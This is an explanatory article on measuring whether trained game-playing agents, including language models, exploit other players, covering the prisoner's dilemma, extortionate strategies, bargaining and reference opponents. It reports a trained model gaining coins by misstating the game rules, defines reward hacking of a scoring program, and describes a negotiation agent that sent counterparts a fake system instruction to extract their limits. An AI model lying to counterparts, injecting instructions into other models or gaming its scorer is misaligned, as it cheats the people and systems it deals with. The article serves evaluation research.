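# Measuring whether a trained agent exploits other players or plays fairly

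## The games, the players and the training

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) acts and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the outcome. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Researchers often apply this method to games with other players, and the agent usually scores higher after training. They can't tell from the score alone whether it rose because the agent now takes advantage of the other players, because it plays better, or because it was lucky in its opponents and draws.

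Two cases show how hard it is to tell exploitation from fair play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for a one-against-one strategy game that ranked first on the public ladder for two months and beat the strongest human players. Losing to a better player is part of such a game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to bargain with OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which they left unchanged and ran at low reasoning effort. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. After roughly 50 training steps the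 small model pulled ahead, after which its reward rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The transcripts show that one of its methods, when it held scissors against rock, was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model gave way.

On a plot of the trained agent's own reward, the two cases look alike.

### Games and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each of them, and a rule that determines each player's payoff from everyone's actions. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each action in every situation that can arise. A language model's policy depends on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as the model's weights, so changing the prompt can change the policy without any training.

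In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Chess is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no cut. The amount an agent wins in such a game cannot by itself distinguish exploitation from good play. In a general-sum game the total can vary, so both players can do well or both can do badly, and an agent can raise its own payoff without lowering anyone else's.

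A social dilemma is a general-sum game in which each player gains in the short run by acting selfishly, but the players earn less in total if they all do so than if they all cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses four standard social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the trust game and the public goods game.

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. In the dilemmas that *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses, full cooperation would leave every player better off than the equilibrium the agents would otherwise reach.

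### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which all of this happens. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

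If the other player cooperates, defection earns 5 points and cooperation earns 3. If the other player defects, defection earns 1 point and cooperation earns none. Defection is therefore better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, although it gives both players 1 point when mutual cooperation would give them 3. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that any four payoffs produce the same dilemma if a lone defector gets the most, each player gets more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets the least. The values 3, 0, 5 and 1 come from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. With these values, steady cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, more than the 2.5 they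 would average by taking turns defecting.

In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly and can react to what happened in earlier rounds. One complete play of the game, called an episode, lasts ten rounds. If both players cooperate in every round, each earns 30 points, and if both always defect, each earns 10. A player who always defects against one who always cooperates earns 50, while the other earns 0.

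Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, since defecting now may lead the other player to stop cooperating later. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, combined a mathematical model with a computer tournament to show that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among uncooperative players and persist once established. A known last round weakens the incentive to cooperate. In a ten-round game, nobody can retaliate after round ten, so defection is the better move in that round. If both players expect that, cooperating in round nine brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to round one. Pal and colleagues tested five language models on this. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 changed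 its play, and it defected only in the last round. An evaluator should therefore record whether the prompt gives the length of the game.

The prompt's wording needs similar care, because language models' training data very likely includes text about the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and called the two actions A and B, while Pal and colleagues used L and R.

### Four fixed strategies

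To see how an agent treats different kinds of player, evaluators pair it with reference opponents, players whose behaviour is known and does not change. Four are enough for most purposes:

- AllC always cooperates.
- AllD always defects.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and from then on always defects.

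Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in whether they forgive. Suppose the other player defects only in round three. Tit-for-tat defects in round four and then cooperates again, and both players finish with 29 points. Grim trigger defects in every round from round four on, and finishes with 41 points to the other player's 11.

The ten-round totals for every pairing follow from the payoff matrix. The row player's total comes first.

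| | AllC | AllD | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| **AllD** | 50, 0 | 10, 10 | 14, 9 | 14, 9 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| **Grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

AllD scores 14 points against tit-for-tat because it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining nine. AllC, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all get the same scores against one another, so an evaluator who watches an agent play only with cooperative players cannot tell which of the three it resembles, or whether it would retaliate.

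The best response depends on the opponent. Against AllC, an agent scores the most by defecting in every round, for a total of 50 points. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, it scores the most by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer retaliate, for a total of 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points.

With these payoffs, two agents can have the same average score but leave their opponents with very different scores. Suppose each agent's score is averaged over two reference opponents, AllC and tit-for-tat. An agent that always defects earns 50 against AllC and 14 against tit-for-tat, an average of 32. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 against each, so it also averages 32. But the constant defector leaves its opponents with 0 and 9 points, an average of 4.5, while the late defector leaves them with 27 each. Evaluators therefore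 have to record the other players' payoffs along with the agent's own. Whether one defection in the last round counts as exploitation depends on the standard of fair play that the evaluator adopts.

Luck also affects the score. If AllD meets an opponent who tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate, AllD earns 5 or 1 points per round with equal chance. Its score averages 30 points per episode with a standard deviation of about 6.3, so it could easily score 22 in one episode and 38 in the next against the same opponent.

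### Training terms

An evaluator measures the effect of training by comparing the trained agent with the base model, which here means the model before the training under study. AI companies often use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has only learned to predict text. The base model in the experiments of Piche and colleagues is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't fit the narrower definition because its makers had already trained it to follow instructions.

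Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the answers it should give. Trained on records of tit-for-tat play, a model learns to imitate tit-for-tat, whatever that earns. Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good play. The model plays, and the algorithm compares the results. Piche and colleagues use a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which plays a group of *K* games and sets the return of each, *G*, against the mean return of the others:

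$$A_k = G_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_m$$

The result, called the advantage, determines whether the algorithm makes the moves of game *k* more or less likely. Their full version makes this comparison round by round and discounts later rewards, but whole games are enough to show the principle. Suppose that a mostly cooperative model plays four games against AllC and earns 30, 30, 30 and 50 points, the last because it happened to defect throughout. The fourth game has an advantage of 50 − 30 = +20, and each of the others has 30 − 36.7 = −6.7, so the update favours defection. The formula does not include the 30 points that AllC lost in the fourth game, so training can produce exploitation that nobody intended.

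What an agent learns depends largely on whom it trains against. If the opponent is frozen, meaning that it does not learn, reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards a best response to that opponent, including its weaknesses. In self-play, the agent plays copies of itself, so the opponent changes whenever the agent does. Developers also use self-play to build skill. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes SPIRAL, a method in which language models play poker and other zero-sum games against themselves to improve their reasoning.

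In a social dilemma, self-play can lower agents' scores as they become readier to defect, so a falling score is no evidence that an agent has become fairer. When Piche and colleagues trained several language models by ordinary reinforcement learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the models' scores began above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down towards it, because the models had become readier to defect and were now meeting defectors. Even when half of the games were played against stored earlier versions, all three runs of ordinary reinforcement learning ended in mutual defection, at 1 point a round. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, report that agents trained against a diverse range of other players came to cooperate. These agents learned to work out a best response during the episode, which made them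 vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they put on one another then led to cooperation.

The finding can depend on the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point during training. In the two bargaining games of Piche and colleagues, the Qwen models earned more for a while than they would have through greedy play, then collapsed into greedy play. Checkpoints from the middle and end of such a run would support opposite conclusions about the same training.

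A seed is a number that fixes random choices. The training seed fixes those made during training, and two runs that differ only in this seed can produce agents with different habits. The evaluation seed fixes those made in the finished agent's test games. Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment, a variant of reinforcement learning that takes the other player's gains into account to produce reciprocity. They trained agents with eight training seeds and played 256 games per seed, which makes 2,048 games for each pairing but only eight separately trained agents. In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight runs learned to do better than constant defection, and the other two ended in constant defection. Playing more test games with one of the six successful agents would not have shown that other runs could fail.

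Fixing the evaluation seed does not always remove the randomness, at least with models that run on a company's servers. Pal and colleagues fixed the seed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and set its temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. When they asked for its first move 50 times, it still cooperated 41 times and defected 9.

### Three meanings of "exploit"

Exploitation is a gain that the agent makes at another player's expense, judged against a stated standard of fair play. Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against the agent. The two properties are independent. AllC exploits nobody, but an opponent can score 50 points against it and leave it with none. AllD leaves AllC with no points, and no opponent can score more than 10 points against AllD. So when a paper describes an agent as "robust against exploitation", the claim is about exploitability,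 and the agent may still exploit every trusting player.

An agent may also exploit a bug in the game's software or in the program that counts the points, and earn reward that it should not get under the rules. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. For example, if the scoring program credits a move twice when the agent writes it twice, an agent that learns to do so scores more, and the other player loses nothing. This is a different problem from exploiting other players, but an evaluator has to rule it out because it also raises the agent's score. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple first check is to add up the two payoffs in each round. The total can only be 6, 5 or 2, so any other total in the logs means that the scoring program is wrong. This check would miss a bug that gives payoffs to the wrong player but keeps the total valid, so it is worth recomputing some payoffs from the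 recorded moves as well.

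## Deciding what counts as exploitation and what counts as fair play

If an agent defects against tit-for-tat in the last round, one evaluator might call it exploitation because it lowers the opponent's score by 3 points, while another might call it correct play in a game with a known end. More data won't settle this disagreement. Evaluators have to choose the standard before they see the results, because afterward they can usually find one that gives the answer they hoped for.

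An evaluator can use four criteria to judge whether an agent exploited another player: whether the other player ended up below a fair baseline payoff, whether the agent broke a norm, whether it took the larger share on terms the other player was better off accepting than refusing, and whether its gain depended on a false statement. These criteria often lead to different answers for the same game.

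### A fair baseline payoff

The simplest standard compares the other player's payoff with a baseline. In the prisoner's dilemma, the obvious baseline is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 30 points over ten rounds. A player that always defects (AllD) leaves one that always cooperates (AllC) with nothing, so AllC loses 30 points relative to the baseline. The comparison needs only these two scores.

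The test should count an agent as exploiting another player only if the agent finishes above the baseline and the other player finishes below it. The other player's shortfall is not enough, because exploitation requires a gain. If an agent meets AllD and defects in every round, for example, both finish 20 points below the baseline, so the test does not count the agent's self-defense as exploitation.

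Payoffs alone can fail to reveal an agent that tries to exploit others and fails. AllD, which defects in every round, gets 14 points against tit-for-tat and leaves it with 9. Both scores are far below the 30 points each player would get from mutual cooperation. An evaluator who relies on payoffs therefore has to include opponents that do not retaliate.

The same result can also look like a loss or a benefit depending on the baseline. A player who averages 1.9 points a round is 1.1 below mutual cooperation but 0.9 above mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, where the coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand, an even split gives that player 50 points and the other 5. Giving all the coins to the winning hand yields 100 and 0, which looks unfair in a single round. But if each player holds the winning hand half the time, both average 50 points this way and only 27.5 with even splits.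 In a game like this, the evaluator should average each player's points over many deals before comparing them with the baseline.

### A broken norm

Another approach judges the agent's moves, regardless of how many points they earn. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) built the reward around the norm that a player should not defect against someone who cooperated in the previous round. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, on an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5 and the other payoffs are the usual 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave both players' previous moves and asked for the action that would achieve the highest possible score, so any encouragement to follow the norm came only from the reward.

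The study compared four rewards, with five training seeds for each. All four also subtracted 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted moves.

| Reward | What the agent receives each round | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff | Defects |
| Deontological | −3 for breaking the norm, otherwise 0 | Almost never breaks the norm, and cooperates in general |
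| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | Cooperates |
| Game and deontological | Its own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm | Cooperates and defects about equally often, but avoids breaking the norm |

The size of the penalty explains the last row. In this game, defection adds 1 point to the agent's payoff whatever the other player does. The penalty of 3 for defecting after the other player has cooperated outweighs that gain. Defecting after the other player has defected carries no penalty, so it still gives the agent a higher reward in that round. The first row shows that selfish training doesn't guarantee a high score, since constant defection scores poorly against tit-for-tat.

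When Tennant and colleagues switched agents from the game reward to a moral reward halfway through training, the agents partly unlearned their defection, and in later tests they played much like agents trained on the moral reward from the start. The researchers also tested the agents in four other games, with new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. Agents trained on the deontological reward still almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. The utilitarian agents cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where the best joint result required defection, so they had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the joint payoff.

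An agent that keeps a norm in one game may not behave well elsewhere. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 conference paper on the same kind of training, reports that moral rewards in numerical games reduced a language model's harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%. The reduction occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pot, not after training on pairwise games of reciprocity.

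The norm is easy to apply as a measuring standard because it requires only the record of moves. It also flags AllD's failed attempt to exploit tit-for-tat, but only once. AllD's opening defection doesn't count, since there was no earlier move. Its defection in round two breaks the norm because it follows tit-for-tat's opening cooperation. Tit-for-tat retaliates from then on, so AllD's remaining eight defections all follow a defection and don't break the norm. An agent can therefore provoke retaliation and then defect for the rest of the game with only one recorded breach.

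### An unequal share that the other player does best to accept

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that keep cooperation going while taking most of the benefit. They called them extortionate. Let *a* be the agent's average payoff per round over a long game and *b* the other player's. The strategy enforces

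$$a - 1 = \chi\,(b - 1)$$

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ (chi), the extortion factor, is a number greater than 1 that the agent chooses. With χ = 3, whatever the other player gains over mutual defection, the agent gains three times as much.

The strategy needs to remember only the last round. One version with χ = 3 works as follows.

| Last round | Payoffs (agent, other) | Probability that the agent now cooperates |
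|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 (85%) |
| Agent cooperated, other defected | 0, 5 | 1/2 |
| Agent defected, other cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove with determinants that these probabilities enforce the equation, but there is a shorter way to see it. Write the agent's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. The probability of cooperating next differs from that number by

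$$\frac{1}{26}\Big[(\text{agent's payoff} - 1) - 3\,(\text{other's payoff} - 1)\Big]$$

After mutual cooperation this is (2 − 6)/26 = −4/26, so the probability drops from 1 to 22/26, or 11/13. After the agent defects and the other player cooperates, it is (4 + 3)/26, so the probability rises from 0 to 7/26. Over a long game the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates settles down, so these changes must average zero. The bracket then averages zero too, which gives the equation above with χ = 3. This argument doesn't depend on the other player's strategy, so the equation holds however they play.

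Against AllC, only two situations occur after the first round. The agent switches from cooperation to defection with probability 2/13, and from defection to cooperation with probability 7/26. In the long run the two switches are equally common, so it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and defects in 4/11. Its payoff is 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or 3.73 points a round, and AllC's is 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one.

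The same calculation for less cooperative opponents shows why the other player does best to give in.

| Other player | Agent cooperates in | Agent's payoff per round | Other's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 64% of rounds | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A player who cares only about its own score therefore moves towards full cooperation, which raises the agent's score further. Press and Dyson simulated such a player, which improved its own score in small steps against an agent with χ = 5. In all ten runs they plotted, the agent ended at its best possible result, scoring 3.94 points to the player's 1.59. They had no proof that this always happens. A player who understands that the agent might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope of better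 terms, but this achieves nothing if the agent never adapts. A player who refuses in this way is in a situation that resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing.

Counting defections understates this kind of exploitation. The agent cooperates in most rounds against AllC, and after mutual cooperation it cooperates again 85% of the time. Yet it takes three quarters of what the two players gain over mutual defection.

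Payoffs against AllC aren't enough to identify extortion either. An agent that defects at random in 4/11 of rounds also earns 3.73 and leaves AllC with 1.91. The difference appears when the other player switches from always cooperating to always defecting. This raises that player's payoff from 1.91 to 3.55 against the random defector but lowers it to 1 against the extortioner. An evaluator therefore needs several opponents with different rates of cooperation, to check whether the payoffs follow the extortion equation and whether cooperating is the other player's best option.

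Trained agents will match the definition only approximately. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the definition requires a precise algebraic relation between the probabilities of cooperating. The relation between payoffs also holds only in the long run. If the χ = 3 agent opens with cooperation and plays ten rounds against AllC, it averages 35.6 points and AllC averages 21.7. Subtracting the 10 points each would get from mutual defection gives a ratio of about 2.2 rather than 3.

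At χ = 1 the equation gives both players equal payoffs, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that satisfy it. Game theory does not set a threshold above 1 at which play becomes exploitation, so the evaluator has to choose one. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* summarises the finding that extortion tends to fail over time in populations where strategies compete and evolve, but this does not help the evaluator, because an agent facing the same compliant customers every day is not under that pressure.

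### A gain that depends on a false statement

When players can talk, an evaluator can examine how the agent got its payoff. In Trust-and-Split, the agent that claimed scissors beat rock got coins by misstating the rules. People can object to that without agreeing on what division is fair, and the evaluator can check the statement against the rules and the agent's private information.

A small model may make a false statement because it has the rules wrong, rather than because it is lying. If so, it should make the mistake whether it holds rock or scissors, and the mistake should hurt it about as often as it helps. If the model makes the mistake only when it helps, a misunderstanding of the rules doesn't explain the pattern.

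To count as exploitation, the false statement must also have changed the outcome. The evaluator can rerun the conversation from just before the statement, with it removed or corrected, and compare the other player's payoffs over many samples. If the payoffs don't change, the agent made a false statement but did not gain by it.

Some falsehoods are part of the game. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand misleads the others within the rules, and a buyer who says "I can't go above $60" when she could pay $90 is using an old bargaining tactic. It seems reasonable to count misstatements about the rules, or about who can see a message, and to record bluffs about one's own limits separately. Withholding information is a separate case, because an agent that doesn't reveal its lowest acceptable price has said nothing false. In a game without messages, nothing counts under this standard, however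 badly the agent treats the other player.

### Why profiting from mistakes is fair in poker

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, an agent that notices this pattern and always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter, and averages 0.25 points a round. The fair baseline is zero, so the agent scores above it and the opponent below. Judged by payoffs alone, this is exploitation, and poker players do call such play exploitative, but most people would call it good play.

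A two-player zero-sum game differs from a social dilemma in what players can secure for themselves. Each player in a zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The rock player can bring its expected loss to zero without anyone's help by playing each move a third of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee only 1 point a round, by always defecting. Getting the 3 points of mutual cooperation requires the partner to cooperate too. AllC's "mistake" is to rely on that cooperation, and if the agent defects, AllC cannot get back to 3 points by playing better.

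Defection also reduces the total payoff from 6 to 5, whereas a win at rock-paper-scissors only moves points from one player to the other. And players in a zero-sum game normally expect their opponents to try to win.

This defence may fail with three or more players, because two can join forces against the third, who may then have no safe strategy. It doesn't excuse cheating, such as misstating the rules, even in a zero-sum game. It also doesn't cover harms that the payoffs leave out, such as a beginner losing rent money.

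### Retaliation and known defectors

The fair baseline and the norm give different results in several common cases. In the table, an agent fails the baseline test if it finishes above 30 points and the other player finishes below 30. It breaches the norm if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent and other player | Points after ten rounds | Fails baseline test? | Breaches of the norm |
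|---|---|---|---|
| AllD against AllC | 50, 0 | Yes | 9 |
| AllD against tit-for-tat | 14, 9 | No | 1 |
| AllD against AllD | 10, 10 | No | 0 |
| Defects only in round ten, against tit-for-tat | 32, 27 | Yes | 1 |
| Extortioner (χ = 3) against AllC | 35.6, 21.7 on average | Yes | 2.8 on average |
| Tit-for-tat against a player who defects only in round three | 29, 29 | No | 0 |
| Grim trigger against the same player | 41, 11 | Yes | 6 |

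Tit-for-tat's retaliation passes both tests. It takes 5 points from a player who has already returned to cooperation, but this only makes up for what tit-for-tat lost in round three. Grim trigger defects seven times in response to one defection, and six of those defections follow a round in which the other player cooperated. Whether that still counts as retaliation depends on a limit the evaluator has to set in advance. A natural limit is one defection for each defection by the other player.

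Retaliation can also continue without anyone intending harm. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. Counting every round in which one player defects while the other cooperates would classify all of these rounds as exploitation. Under the norm, only the accidental defection counts as exploitation, because every later defection responds to one in the previous round.

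Defecting against a known defector is self-defence, since cooperating would give the defector 5 points and the agent none. But in round one the agent has no evidence about its opponent unless the prompt supplies some, and an agent that opens with defection against AllD may do so against everyone. The evaluator can check this by comparing the agent's first move when the prompt has no information about the opponent with its first move when the prompt includes a record of the opponent's past defections. Only defection in the second case supports a claim of self-defence.

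### Hard bargaining

Negotiation is harder to judge because it mixes conflict with common interest. Suppose a seller could get $50 for a chair from a used-furniture shop, and a buyer could get a similar one there for $90. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. At $85, the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $5, which is $15 less than the buyer would get from an even split. If the seller refuses to lower the price, the buyer still does best by accepting. This is the same pattern as extortion, with the seller gaining seven times as much as the buyer, yet many people would call it ordinary hard bargaining as long as the buyer knows the alternatives and is free to leave.

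No single score can describe such an outcome. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports several scores separately for a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and held more than 180,000 negotiations. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026, according to MIT Sloan (2026), where most of the researchers work. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role.

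The researchers scored the negotiations as follows:

- Value claimed was what the agent got for itself. For the chair, this was the difference between the agreed price and the agent's best alternative, and for the contracts it was the agent's points, out of a maximum of 3,500.
- Value created was the sum of both sides' points. It applied only to the contracts, where the two sides could trade concessions on issues that mattered more to one than to the other.
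- Subjective value was the counterpart's rating of the outcome, the process, the relationship and the fairness of the negotiation.
- Efficiency was the number of messages, with fewer counting as better.

They also recorded whether the agents reached a deal. No deal counted as zero value claimed in the chair negotiations and as 500 points for each side in the contract exercises. The agents reached a deal in 68% of the chair negotiations, 69% of the employment negotiations and 63% of the rental negotiations.

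For a question about exploitation, the most useful number is the counterpart's points, which can be calculated from two of these scores by subtracting value claimed from value created. If an agent earns 2,400 points and the two sides create 4,800, the counterpart also gets 2,400. If they create only 3,800 and the agent still earns 2,400, the counterpart gets 1,400.

The results changed depending on whether impasses were counted. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and force). Across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more points in the contract exercises because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. These are associations, so some other feature of the instructions may explain part of them.

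In a made-up example of this reversal, each agent gets 500 points when talks fail. A hard bargainer that gets 2,000 points per deal but closes only half its negotiations averages 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 500 = 1,250. An agent that gets 1,700 per deal and closes 80% averages 1,460. An evaluator who looks only at completed deals would rank the hard bargainer first and would miss what the counterparts lost when talks broke down.

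One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to bargain ruthlessly and disregard fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents often walked away from it and that it struggled to claim value. Another, "Inject+Voss", was among the best at claiming value. It sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening position to their best and final one, and assured them that the answers "will not be visible to me". It then used the answers, asking "how am I supposed to do that?" when a counterpart proposed worse terms than those it had revealed. This gain rested on a false statement, so it counts as exploitation under the honesty standard even if the final price was close to an even split.

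Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. The agent that earned the most points in the contract exercises ranked second for counterpart satisfaction and was in the 99th percentile for value created. Its instructions told it to prepare carefully before each negotiation and to hide its reasoning from the other side. That is much closer to playing better than to exploiting, but its points alone would not have shown which it was doing.

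Satisfaction is still weak evidence of fairness. Language models produced the ratings in the competition, and their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human scores in a separate check on 228 ratings by human negotiators. A counterpart can also be content with a bad deal. The instructions for "Therapist 2.0" told it to build rapport above all else, and to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well on both value claimed and satisfaction. An evaluator would have to look at its counterparts' points to know whether they also did well.

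A low impasse rate can mislead in the same way. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautioning that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly. Walkouts are therefore least useful for detecting unfair pressure when the other side has no good alternative to a deal.

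## How exploit rates are defined against reference opponents

An exploit rate is the share of rounds, opportunities or episodes in which an agent exploits the other player. It depends on the opponent as well as the agent, so the opponents should be chosen before the formula. For example, in ten rounds, an agent that always defects exploits AllC ten times, tit-for-tat once and AllD never.

### What each opponent reveals

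AllC never retaliates, so it shows whether the agent takes points that it can get without risk. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a language model that played 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents without being told their strategies. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers estimated how strongly it believed that it was facing AllC and how likely it was to defect. In one game against AllC, the estimated probability of defection rose sharply in round 14, once the model had concluded that its opponent was AllC. An agent that takes this long to become convinced would look fair in a ten-round test, so some longer games against AllC are worth running.

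An agent can also exploit every opponent except AllC. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three language models play against opponents that moved at random, some more hostile than others. One model, Llama3, was uncooperative and exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated, so testing it only against AllC would have missed the exploitation.

Games against tit-for-tat show whether the agent stops defecting once the opponent punishes defection. An agent that defects in round one, meets retaliation and then cooperates has responded to the punishment. But cooperating with tit-for-tat is also in a selfish agent's interest, so a fair agent and a purely selfish one can play alike for nine rounds, and the evaluator needs games against AllC to tell them apart.

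Playing against AllD, which always defects, tests whether the agent can defend itself. The agent can't exploit AllD, because AllD never cooperates, but defecting against it is self-defence only if the agent treats other players better. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 defected consistently in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its opponent did, while Claude-3.7-Sonnet adapted its play to opponents that always defected. Both models would defect against AllD, but only Claude would seem to be doing so in response to AllD's play.

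A random opponent cooperates or defects with equal chance each round, whatever the agent does. It is mainly useful because it lets the evaluator see how the agent reacts to both moves. In ten rounds the agent faces about five cooperations and five defections, whereas against AllC it never faces a defection. Random play also serves as a check on the whole set-up. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ten games for language models, uses the random player as a "sanity check", because a model that can't beat it probably hasn't understood the game.

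Other opponents fall between these extremes. *SODE* (2026) pairs language models with generous and extortionate strategies, and compares how often the models cooperate with each. A model that rarely cooperates with an extortionate partner may be sensibly refusing bad terms, so the evaluator should not count this as evidence of exploitation.

### Opponents that can talk

A scripted strategy can play the prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot bargain or answer an argument. For games with messages, an evaluator can train one opponent to cooperate and another to defect, which is how Piche and colleagues obtained reference opponents for Trust-and-Split. Another option is a frozen language model, which is convenient but may have weaknesses that other models don't share. If GPT-OSS-120B accepts the claim that scissors beat rock, another model may not, so it is better to use several models. The evaluator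 should also record each model's exact version and sampling settings, because a company can update a model it hosts.

A third option is to give one language model several characters. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three such profiles in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. Agents that meet can talk and agree on a trade, then either deliver what they promised or break the agreement.

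| | Altruist | Normie (neutral) | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning, from −1 (self-interest) to 1 (altruism) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Importance of trust, fairness and cooperation, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Priority of self-interest, from 1 to 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Goal in the prompt | Everyone survives | Survival needs explained, values left open | Accumulate as much as possible |

This pool of test partners is useful because it covers both extremes and the middle, and every partner can hold a conversation. The same model can also play all three, so differences in general ability aren't confused with differences in character.

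The results also show why an evaluator should check how such partners behave before relying on their labels. Hsing and colleagues gave the same exploiter prompt to two populations of Qwen3-14B, one unmodified and one they had fine-tuned on arguments for cooperation in a different game. The unmodified agents completed 21.6% of their trades, and the fine-tuned agents completed 91.5%. An agent tested against the fine-tuned population would have met a far more cooperative partner, even though both populations were labeled "exploiter".

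Characters can also change during the test. After each encounter, a Sugarscape agent reviews its beliefs and may shift its leaning by up to 0.1. In a population of only Normies, the share of successful trades fell from 50% in the first 20 time steps to 18% in steps 61 to 80. This drift is part of what the study investigates, but a reference opponent's behaviour has to stay fixed, so an evaluator who borrows the profiles should turn off the updates or start each episode with a fresh copy of the partner.

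### Keeping training opponents out of the test

Suppose an agent trains against AllC and then defects against AllC in every test round. This shows that the agent learned the best response to that script, but not how it would treat a trusting player it had never met. Cooperative results have the same problem, since an agent may have learned to cooperate only with the opponents in the test. Evaluators therefore keep separate lists of training and test opponents. For example, *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) allows each strategy to appear in only one of its three pools.

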